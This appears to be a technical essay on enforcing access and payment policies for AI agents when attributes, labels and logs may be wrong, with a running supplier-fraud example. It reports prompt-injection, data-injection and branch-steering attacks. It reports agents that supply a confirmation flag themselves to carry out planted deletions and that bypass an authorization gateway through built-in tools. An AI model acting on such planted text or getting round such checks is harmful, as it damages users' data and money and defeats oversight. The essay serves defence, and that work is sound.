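Most software currently ignores the labels, so a supplier who marks a tool as destructive will usually change nothing. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. They found that 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and 7 asked for approval before such calls regardless of the destructive label. One used a language model to decide, and only one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, based the decision on the annotations.

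The researchers tested the consequences with a note-deleting tool and planted text that asked the agent to delete the user's tax records. When a "destructive" annotation was the tool's only safeguard, all 180 attempted deletions went through. A second version of the tool refused to delete anything unless the call included `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, the models added it themselves and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. All five models were low-cost, and one never attempted the attacker's deletion, so stronger models might attempt it less often. The tool has the same weakness with any model, because the agent can supply the confirmation itself.

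The test system in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) avoids this. Before any call that changes data, ordinary code looks up the tool's annotation in a trusted local source and sets "approved" to false if the model made the request.

Many policies also depend on a tool's written description, because an administrator or a model uses it to assign the risk label. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the descriptions and code of tools from 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%) and at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers. In an accuracy test on real tools, 96% of the mismatches their checker reported were genuine.

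Most of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function, and often the description listed features that didn't exist. About a quarter were side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. If a company's policy let "local" tools read confidential files, it would allow this tool to send those files out. Another tool was described as requiring the user's approval for each order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately.

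Even a careful reading of a tool's description can't fully establish its risk. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined a system that predicts from descriptions alone whether a tool could expose an agent to planted instructions. For 97 tools, the system's risk labels agreed on average 69.8% of the time with the judgements of people who had inspected the source code. The labels are useful for deciding which tools to inspect first, but too unreliable for a rule that grants access.

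### One mislabelled document

Documents carry labels too, and data-export rules depend on them. Suppose the company forbids agents to email confidential documents to outsiders, but a clerk mistakenly labels a spreadsheet of every supplier's prices "public". V17's sales representative asks for the current price list, and the agent attaches the spreadsheet to an email. The enforcement point intercepts the email, the decision point reads "public", and the policy correctly allows a public document to leave, so V17 receives its competitors' prices.

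The error can spread to other documents. A common rule gives a new document the strictest label among its sources. If *L*(*d*) is 0 for a public document, 1 for an internal one and 2 for a confidential one, then a summary of documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ gets the label

*L*(summary) = max(*L*(*d*₁), …, *L*(*d*ₙ)).

If the agent summarises the price spreadsheet together with nine public documents, the summary is labelled 0 when it should be labelled 2. The policy will then let out the summary and anything the agent later writes from it. If one of the nine documents had been confidential and correctly labelled, the policy would have blocked the summary, but only by luck.

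A low labeling error rate gives less protection when an agent can keep trying. Suppose 1% of the company's confidential documents carry a public label. The export rule stops 99 out of 100 mistaken attachments. But an agent following a planted instruction may try one document after another, since most policy engines return a refusal and let it continue. If the errors are independent and the agent tries 100 confidential documents, the chance that at least one has a public label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

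### Scores that combine several signals

A label stays the same until somebody changes it, but the risk of an action can change within minutes. Risk-adaptive access control therefore estimates the risk of each request and uses the estimate in its decision, so the same user can get different answers on different days. If malware infects Dana's laptop, her role is still "payer" and V17's status is still clear, so the payer and vendor rules do not block her payment. A risk score can rise as soon as monitoring software detects the infection.

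NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) describes a general design for decisions of this kind. "Zero trust" means that a request gets no special treatment for coming from inside the company's network. The policy engine decides whether to grant access by running a trust algorithm, whose inputs include the user's attributes and past behaviour, reports of new attacks, and the state of the device. A monitoring system supplies facts about the device, such as whether it has current security patches, unapproved software or known vulnerabilities.

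SecurityWeek summarises two distinctions that NIST draws between trust algorithms. A criteria-based algorithm requires the request to meet a set of conditions, while a score-based one adds up weighted evidence and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, while a contextual one also uses the user's recent activity. This requires more record-keeping but can reveal a stolen credential when the pattern of requests becomes unusual.

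A risk score can also trigger a milder response than refusal. *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, from the industry analyst firm KuppingerCole, points out that XACML's obligations suit risk-adaptive policies. A policy could then send a payment with a middling score to a manager for review.

#### When one signal is missing

Suppose the company averages three risk signals, each scored from 0 to 100, and blocks a payment when the average is 70 or more. The payment to V17 scores 90 for being unlike Dana's usual payments and 90 for recent reports of fraud against similar suppliers. The third signal, her laptop's health, is missing because the monitoring service is down.

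If the software counts the missing signal as zero, the score is (90 + 90 + 0) / 3 = 60, and the payment goes through. If it averages the two signals it has, the score is 90, and the policy blocks the payment. The signals and the threshold are the same, so the outcome depends on how the programmer chose to handle missing values.

Neither choice is always the cautious one. Some systems compute a trust score instead, where a high number favours access:

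| Treatment of the missing signal | Score | Risk score that blocks at 70 or more | Trust score that allows at 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 60 | Allowed | Denied |
| Average the other two | 90 | Blocked | Allowed |

Treating missing values as zero makes a system fail open if it uses a risk score and fail closed if it uses a trust score. A developer who copies this rule from one kind of system to the other reverses its effect.

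A better method is to calculate the range of possible scores, as extended evaluation does for missing attributes. If the laptop's true signal is *x*, the risk score is (180 + *x*) / 3, which lies between 60 and about 93. The policy should block the payment if *x* is at least 30 and allow it otherwise. Since *x* could fall on either side of 30, the engine should escalate the payment or wait for the signal.

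Device signals can be missing even when nothing has broken. In one arrangement that NIST describes, people connect through a portal from devices without the company's software. The company can examine these devices only when they connect, and may not be able to monitor them continuously for malware or missing patches.

#### When one signal is false

A device-health signal can also be wrong because the device is infected. If software on Dana's laptop reports the laptop's condition, malware that gains control of it may be able to change the report. One of NIST's designs runs approved applications in an isolated compartment to protect them in case the device is compromised.

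Suppose all three risk signals for the payment should be 90, which would give a score of 90 and block it. If malware changes the health signal to 0, the score falls to 60 and the payment goes through, even though the other two signals correctly show high risk.

Using more signals helps against this attack. With ten equally weighted signals of 90, changing one to 0 only lowers the average to 81, and the policy still blocks the payment. But averaging weakens genuine warnings by the same amount. If one signal is correctly set to 100 and the other nine are 0, the score is 10.

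This is why a score should not override a fixed rule. Suppose the company replaces the vendor rule with a risk signal that is 100 for a vendor under review. If the other two signals are 10 each, the average is 40, which is below the limit of 70, so the company makes a payment that its compliance team wanted to stop. It is safer to allow a payment only if the fixed rules permit it and the score is below 70. A false low score can then defeat the score check, but not the vendor rule.

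### What the agent has already done

Some risks come from a sequence of actions, such as reading a confidential database and then sending an email. Similarly, an agent may need a password to log in to a vendor's portal and may also have a good reason to email the vendor, but once the agent has read the password, it is in the model's context and can end up in the email. The policy therefore needs a record that the agent read the password.

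The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. The Model Context Protocol post cites a demonstration in which the instruction was in the description of a calendar event and the agent also had a tool for running code. Users often combine tools from several suppliers, none of whom can know what else the agent has used. A supplier can't accurately label the risk of an email search tool, because that risk depends on the rest of the session.

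Labels and history work better together. The post's example of a suitable rule blocks tools that reach outsiders once a session has accessed private data. The labels identify which tools reach outsiders, and the history shows whether the agent has accessed private data. Either a false label or a missing event can make the rule fail.

#### Temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon sells a policy engine that keeps this kind of history. The AWS manual page *Temporal policies* describes rules for the AgentCore service that depend on earlier events in a session. The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. A rule can count events, add up their values, or require that a certain event happened within a given period. In one example, an agent may sell shares only if the engine has recorded an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares within the past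 hour.

HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an Amazon blog post, explains that the engine keeps a separate history for each combination of a principal (the party making the requests) and a session ID. The agent cannot access the stored history, which is a considerable advantage over asking the model what it has done. But the history covers only calls that go through Amazon's gateway, so if the agent reads a password through its own code, the engine does not record the read.

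With these tools, the company could forbid any payment that takes the session's total above 10,000 unless a manager has approved it. When a rule counts or adds up actions of the same kind as the current request, the engine includes that request. If Dana's agent pays V17 8,400 and then proposes another 8,400 in the same session, the total would be 16,800 and the second payment would need approval.

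Now suppose the agent makes three payments of 8,400 to V17, each in a separate session. Each session starts with an empty history and ends with a total of 8,400. No payment triggers the approval rule, although V17 has received 25,200.

This can happen without any forgery. Dana may open a new conversation for each invoice. Every session total that reaches the decision point is correct, but the company presumably cared about how much money left without a manager's consent across all sessions. The approval rule would have to read a total for each payer or vendor to capture that amount.

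The caller also controls where a session begins. The Model Context Protocol has no sessions of its own, and Amazon's gateway doesn't create session IDs, so the company's application has to generate one and send it with each request. A request without an ID fails with an error. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls applies within each session, not across all of a caller's sessions. If the agent's own code can choose the ID, it can therefore get a new allowance of calls by using a new ID.

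History can also go missing in several less obvious ways:

- A time condition can look back 24 hours at most. In a longer session, an agent could read a password and email it a day later.
- When an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, the engine ends all active sessions. The replacement sessions have no history, so an agent that had already paid 8,400 could pay another 8,400 without approval.
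- The engine records an action's result only after the action finishes. A rule that adds up completed payments can miss one that is still in progress, so AWS advises callers to wait for each result before sending a request that depends on it.
- If a request passes through other companies' software, that software has to forward a token that lets the engine connect the agent's actions. The engine also can't follow a session into another account or region.

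A secret can also outlast the session. An agent might read a password from a file in one session and save it in its notes, then open the notes in another session and email them. The second session contains no record of where the password came from. FORGE's event graph would have the same problem unless it kept the link between the notes and the original file.

### When the log is incomplete or contradictory

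An engine can't tell from a history alone whether it is complete. If the logging service fails for a minute, the history looks the same as if the agent had done nothing during that minute. As with a missing attribute, the effect on a decision depends on how the rule uses the missing event:

| Rule | Missing entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No outside email after reading a password | The agent read a password | The policy wrongly allows the email |
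| No session total above 10,000 without approval | An earlier payment | The total is too low, and the policy may wrongly allow a payment |
| No payment above the limit unless a manager approved it | The manager's approval | The policy wrongly blocks the payment |

Logs can also contradict each other. The payment service may have recorded a payment to V17 that is missing from the agent framework's log, perhaps because the framework crashed before writing its entry. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) covers how to check policies when logs have gaps or conflict. Basin's group also built MonPoly, which can check rules about sequences of events either as the events occur or later from logs. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) describes the tool.

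A policy can handle gaps in the log by adding "unknown" to the usual values of true and false, as the logician Stephen Kleene did. Suppose a rule blocks an email if the agent has read a password and the recipient is an outsider. If a gap in the log makes the first condition unknown, the policy can still allow an email to a colleague, because the second condition is false and both must be true to block it. If the recipient is an outsider, the result is unknown, and the policy can escalate the email.

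When the logs contradict each other, the company needs a rule for deciding which to believe, and the cautious choice depends on the event's effect. The company should count a payment toward the session's total if it appears in either log, but accept the manager's approval only if it appears in both. A single rule such as "always trust the payment service" would be simpler, but the company would then act on that service's errors even when the other log was correct.

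Other methods check incomplete logs after the event. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) separates strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about what the log is missing. An auditor could then report that the payments to V17 followed the rules provided that a manager approved the second one, and ask the manager whether they did.

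*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a method for checking a policy in stages. The method checks as much of the policy as the current log allows and leaves a smaller policy that contains only the open questions. When more entries arrive, it checks what remains. The paper proves the method correct. The method was designed to handle real privacy laws, including HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

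When log entries are missing, an auditor can leave a question open until they arrive, but a runtime policy has to hold the payment to do the same. The entries may never arrive if the logging service lost them.

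## Making the facts harder to forge or lose

An accounts system can check its records against one another but not against the world. David Clark and David Wilson made this point in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, a 1987 paper on how businesses protect their data from fraud and error. In their model, staff can change important records only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. Such a program can ensure that the amount owed to V17 equals the sum of its unpaid invoices, but the two will still match if one of those invoices is for goods that never arrived.

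Clark and Wilson therefore relied on people as well. Under separation of duty, different employees order the goods, record their arrival and authorise the payment, so a dishonest employee would need accomplices. Somebody also has to compare the records with what they describe. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge summary of the model, gives the examples of counting the stock and checking the company's money against its ledgers.

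These safeguards could have stopped the thief who got his account number onto V17's record, since one clerk changed the record based on one email. But they would have worked only if a second employee had phoned V17 instead of just comparing the clerk's entry with the same email.

Most remedies for agent systems protect a fact after someone has recorded it. They differ in which wrong facts they remove and what the company has to trust instead.

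| Remedy | Wrong facts it can remove | Wrong facts it leaves | What the company must now trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from outside the agent | Forged by the agent or by text it reads | False records | The gateway and the source systems | Every tool must go through the gateway |
| Signed facts for one payment | Altered, swapped or outdated on the way | False before signing | The signer and its key | A fresh signature for each payment |
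| Attestation | False reports from altered software | Errors in approved software and its data | The security chip and the list of approved versions | New approval after every update |
| Information-flow labels | Untrusted values that pass as trusted | False values from a trusted source | The labels and the tracking software | Unfinished work |
| A second source | Errors that one source makes alone | Errors that both sources share | That the sources are independent | More refusals of good payments |
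| Narrow authority | Facts the policy no longer needs at payment time | Errors made when granting the authority | Whoever grants it | Less flexibility |

### Facts from outside the agent

A policy shouldn't take a fact from the agent if another system can supply it, because the agent may be repeating text that an attacker wrote. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares a written claim about a message's origin to an email header, because an attacker can forge either. Warning the model about such text helps only partly. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) cites a test in which a warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

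*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that establishes the user's identity without relying on the agent. When Dana writes a message, her software computes a code from the message, the session, the time, a random number and a secret key that she shares with the gateway. The gateway recomputes the code to check the message. It rejects the message if the time is more than five minutes off or if it has already received the random number. Otherwise it records Dana as the session's current user. The agent must include the ID of her latest message with every tool call, and the gateway looks up her permissions itself. Text in an invoice claiming the finance director's authority does not affect this lookup.

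Kodathala tested the gateway on nine cases based on a study of misbehaving agents. The gateway blocked all nine, while a simplified alternative that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the other five, an outsider asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so only the requester's identity distinguished a bad request from a good one. Kodathala also wrote the alternative, so the test measures what checking identity adds rather than how finished products compare.

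As with any identity check, planted text can still lead the agent to misuse Dana's own permissions. The agent may also be able to bypass the gateway. In trials with two agent frameworks that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

Taking facts from infrastructure also makes them harder to lose. The gateway can fetch a vendor's status if the agent leaves it out, and schema validation can reject the request if the status is still missing.

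### Signed facts for one payment

A fact may pass through several programs between its source and the decision point. A digital signature lets the decision point detect any change on the way. Suppose the compliance team's software signs this statement about V17:

```
{
  "issuer": "compliance.company.example",
  "vendor": "V17",
  "under_review": false,
  "checked_at": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T09:31:00Z",
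  "payment": "hash of the vendor, account, amount and invoice",
  "nonce": "7f3a91"
}
```

Without the vendor number, an attacker could attach V71's clean status to a payment to V17. The decision point would also accept a statement from before the review if the times were missing. The hash, a short fingerprint of the payment's details, prevents anyone from using the statement for a different payment. The nonce is a random number that the decision point accepts only once. Token exchange puts similar limits on identities by naming an audience and an expiry time.

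The signature protects only the details it covers. If the hash above left out the account number, a program in the middle could change the account without invalidating the signature. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has one for signing selected parts of a web request, and the risks listed in it include insufficient coverage and replay of old signatures.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to purchases by agents. In the version that *ActWithin* (2026) describes, a user who won't be present for the purchase approves an open mandate, which sets limits and identifies the agent's key. The agent later signs a closed mandate for the purchase. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), each party that verifies the mandates must independently check the signatures and limits, and must reject a closed mandate that has expired or already been used. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification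 for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes an extra layer to prevent replay, in which a single-use nonce ties together the mandates for one purchase.

None of these signatures covers the reasons for the agent's choice. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) notes that merchants fully control the free-text descriptions an agent reads while it compares products. A merchant could manipulate the agent through a description, and every signature on the resulting purchase would still be valid.

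### Attestation of software

If an attacker replaces the program that reads the vendor database, the new program can sign false statements with the real key. Attestation can reveal the replacement. When the server starts, a security chip records a hash of the software. The decision point sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The decision point then compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

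This check establishes which software is running, but not whether it works properly or has accurate data. An approved program with a bug still passes, and a program that works correctly will report the thief's account number if that is the data it receives.

A simpler version of the idea applies to tool descriptions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a defence for agents that operate websites and other tools. COBRA records a hash of each description the user approves and stops if the description later changes. It blocked all five attacks that altered an approved description, and four of them succeeded without this check.

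But a hash of the description doesn't cover the tool's code. Kodathala mentions postmark-mcp, an email package that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal email. If its description stayed the same, COBRA's check would not have revealed the change. A hash of the code would have revealed it, but somebody would still have needed to read the new code before approving it.

### Labels that follow the data

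FORGE records which events may have influenced an action, and information-flow labels do something similar for individual values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents Fides, which labels every value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. A value that draws on two others is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both can read it. If Dana and Lee can read one file, and Dana and an auditor can read another, only Dana can read a summary of both.

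Reading one untrusted email would block every later payment the agent proposed, as in FORGE's information-flow policy. Fides therefore stores the email in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the email. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and answer questions about it. The software can restrict its answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert instructions.

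Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded, and with Fides and its policy checks none did. The cost in unfinished work was high even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
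| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its contents, which the policy blocks on purpose. An agent that pays suppliers according to emailed invoices would have the same problem. Some of the other losses came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%.

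The security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from. Fides also tracks only direct copying of information, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices.

#### CaMeL and the tests that followed

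Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program for the whole task before the agent opens any documents, so text planted in a document can change a value but can't add a step to the program. A second model, which has no tools, handles the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records at every tool call.

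In later tests, researchers found several ways around this design. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that contain no instructions. The attacker writes text in one field of a record and punctuates it so that part of it looks like a separate field. For example, a supplier's comment could include punctuation that appears to end the comment, followed by a fake "approved by" entry. A conventional parser would treat all of this text as the comment, but a language model may treat the fake entry as real.

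Against GPT-5.2 without extra defences, planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but these data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL's results depended on how strictly it tracked the data:

| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without data tracking | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Normal tracking did little because a bug in CaMeL's software dropped the label of any value that the second model extracted from untrusted text. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

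The researchers also added random characters to the real field names so that attackers couldn't imitate them. This cut successful attacks to 28.7% and left most of the agent's work unaffected. Many of the remaining attacks added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total. The approval rule avoids this problem if ordinary code reads the session's total from the payment ledger.

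Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary inside its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email to the outsider. The researchers then sent data separately from instructions and rejected any instruction that contained text from a tool. No attack on their benchmark succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5 had also resisted every attack without a defence, so the benchmark can't show how much the remedy helps the strongest models.

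An attacker may not need to add a step if the program already contains a harmful one. Suppose an agent plans to pay supplier V17 immediately if its invoice is overdue and otherwise ask Dana. If V17 writes "overdue" on the invoice, the agent pays without asking her. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Zingrillo and colleagues found that it succeeded in 89.5% of attempts against an agent with separate planning and reading models. COBRA fixes the permitted destinations and values for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. It stopped every attack and kept 97% of the other agent's performance on harmless tasks. Its designers also wrote the benchmark, so independent attackers might find weaknesses they missed.

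Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL performs tasks about as well as other agents. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own defence finished 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss with stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The older results therefore probably overstate the loss with current models, although it remains substantial.

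A company can also recover lost work by asking people for help. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extend Fides so that a user can endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions. But an endorsement makes the whole email trusted, including any wrong account number that the user overlooked.

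As with FORGE, the thief's account number would probably pass, because it comes from the company's own vendor database. To catch it, the label would have to record that the clerk copied the number from an email. Fides could represent this with a label listing everyone who may have contributed to a value, but only if the vendor database kept that information. Labels are also easy to lose inside an agent system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that they can disappear when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs, and *AGATE* had trouble with rewritten values too.

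### A second source

Suppose two sources each wrongly approve 2% of bad payments, and the policy requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, both wrongly approve 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of bad payments. If both copy the same upstream record, they make the same errors and the rate stays at 2%.

Real sources are usually somewhere in between. If each source has an error rate of *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both wrongly approve is

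*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The second source also affects good payments. If each source wrongly refuses 2% of them and the errors are independent, at least one refuses 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. With the same correlation for both kinds of error, the results are:

| Correlation | Bad payments approved | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 3.76% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
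| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the combined check about six times weaker than the independent figure suggests.

Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common fraud is. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 payments are fraudulent. One source lets through two frauds on average and refuses 198 good payments. Adding a second, independent source stops nearly all the remaining fraud but refuses about 194 more good payments. If each fraud costs 8,400, the second source pays for itself only when sorting out an unnecessary refusal costs less than about 85.

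An attacker will look for the record that the sources share. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether false warnings could make three models abandon their tasks. When attackers forged the labels on a warning's origin, the models abandoned 0%, 20% and 7% of tasks, close to the rates with honest labels. The models often checked the warning against an authoritative record, and when attackers changed that record, the abandonment rates rose to 100%, 93% and 93%. Better reasoning would not have helped, because stopping was the right response to what the record now contained.

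For V17, the phone number on the vendor record is a poor second source, because a thief who can change the account number may be able to change the phone number too. The phone number in a paper contract is a better source.

### Needing fewer facts

A company can design an agent's authority so that the policy doesn't need some of the facts that could be wrong. Hardy's capabilities work this way, because the permission itself identifies the resource. Tran and colleagues propose that agents start with no access and receive narrow, revocable capabilities for each task. A trusted policy authority would issue each one for a specified destination, type of data and purpose. Tran and colleagues leave open how detailed these capabilities should be.

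Suppose Dana obtains a capability to pay 8,400 once, to one account, for one invoice, by Friday. When the agent proposes the payment, the policy compares it with the capability and doesn't have to look up Dana's role or interpret her request again. The company checks those facts when it issues the capability and may have time to phone V17. If compliance opens a review on Thursday, the capability won't reflect it, and neither would Wu and colleagues' single-use grant, so the policy still has to check for revocations at payment time.

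The capability can also preserve an earlier mistake. AAIF gives the example of an agent that reads a support ticket with a typo and updates account 132 when the customer meant 123. A capability limited to account 123 would block the update. But if the software took the account number from the same ticket, the capability would allow the update to account 132.

Narrow authority reduces flexibility. On a set of banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. COBRA avoids some refusals by asking the user for missing details while it plans, much as IntentFlow asked about endpoints it couldn't identify. Asking doesn't help with open-ended requests, such as Dana's request to pay whatever is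 due this week.

Making actions reversible is another way to reduce the need for facts. The company could hold any payment to a recently changed account for two days and ask V17 to confirm the change. The policy then depends only on whether the account changed recently, not on who owns it. The company avoids the loss only if V17 catches the false change during the hold. The company has to reach the real V17, though, and an email would go to the thief who controls V17's mailbox. Honest suppliers that change accounts also wait two days longer for their money.

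Some actions have no useful holding period because their effects spread immediately. Once a competitor has read V17's price list, the disclosure can't be undone. Harmful information in an agent's memory is also hard to remove, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that this becomes harder once the agent has shared it with others.

### Testing each attribute

A company can find out which facts its policy depends on by damaging them one at a time in a test system. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA in a similar way. They switched off one protection at a time, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0% to an average of 87.6%, which confirmed that the protections were doing the work. For the payment policy, the procedure is:

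1. For each attribute, set up a payment that the policy should block because of that attribute alone. Confirm that it does.
2. Remove the attribute and record the verdict.
3. Replace it with an older value that would have allowed the payment, and keep the old date.
4. Replace it with a false value on its way to the decision point.
5. Put the false value in the source system, so that it arrives with a valid signature and a current date.
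6. Mark every change that turns a denial into an approval. An escalation counts as a denial, because the money doesn't move.

The four payment rules read eight attributes, so the procedure takes 32 tests. Suppose the company first writes the rules in Cedar, with one permit rule for payers and forbid rules for everything else, and the attributes have no dates or signatures. Then 30 of the 32 tested changes lead to approval. The two exceptions are removing the user's identity and removing the user's role, which the permit rule needs.

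The company then makes several repairs. The rules now block a payment unless every attribute is present and acceptable. Each source signs its values for one payment, and the policy rejects any value more than a minute old. The company also compares invoices with purchase orders, the session's total with the bank's list of payments, and the user's role with the payroll system. However, payroll and the staff directory both copy job roles from the same personnel database. A second run gives these verdicts:

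| Attribute | Why the policy should block the payment | Removed | Aged | Changed on the way | Changed at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity | Lee, who isn't a payer, has taken over Dana's session | Deny | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| User's role | Dana stopped being a payer yesterday | Deny | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| Invoice's vendor | A clerk corrected the vendor to V71 yesterday | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
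| Invoice's amount | A clerk corrected the amount to 4,800 yesterday | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| User's request | Dana cancelled her request an hour ago | Deny | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| V17's review status | Compliance opened a review this morning | Deny | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| Session's total | The agent paid 2,000 an hour ago, so this payment needs approval | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
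| Manager's approval | The total is above 10,000 and the manager has withdrawn consent | Deny | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |

All five approvals come from values that were false at the source. The second source for Dana's role didn't help because both systems copy the personnel database, which the test changed. Purchase orders and the bank's list helped because other people maintain them.

Even if the company fixed these five cases, the result would hold only under the conditions it tested. A session total that is 40 seconds old passes the age limit but omits a payment the agent made 20 seconds ago. An attacker may also falsify two attributes together, such as an invoice and its purchase order. Testing every pair of attributes with every combination of the four changes would take another 448 tests. None of these tests covers a payment that bypasses the enforcement point.

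The test also can't show whether the policy leaves out a fact it needs. When the thief's account number is on V17's record, all eight attributes can be true despite the fraud. To catch it, the company would have to add the account's owner to the policy's attributes and find a source that can confirm who owns the account.
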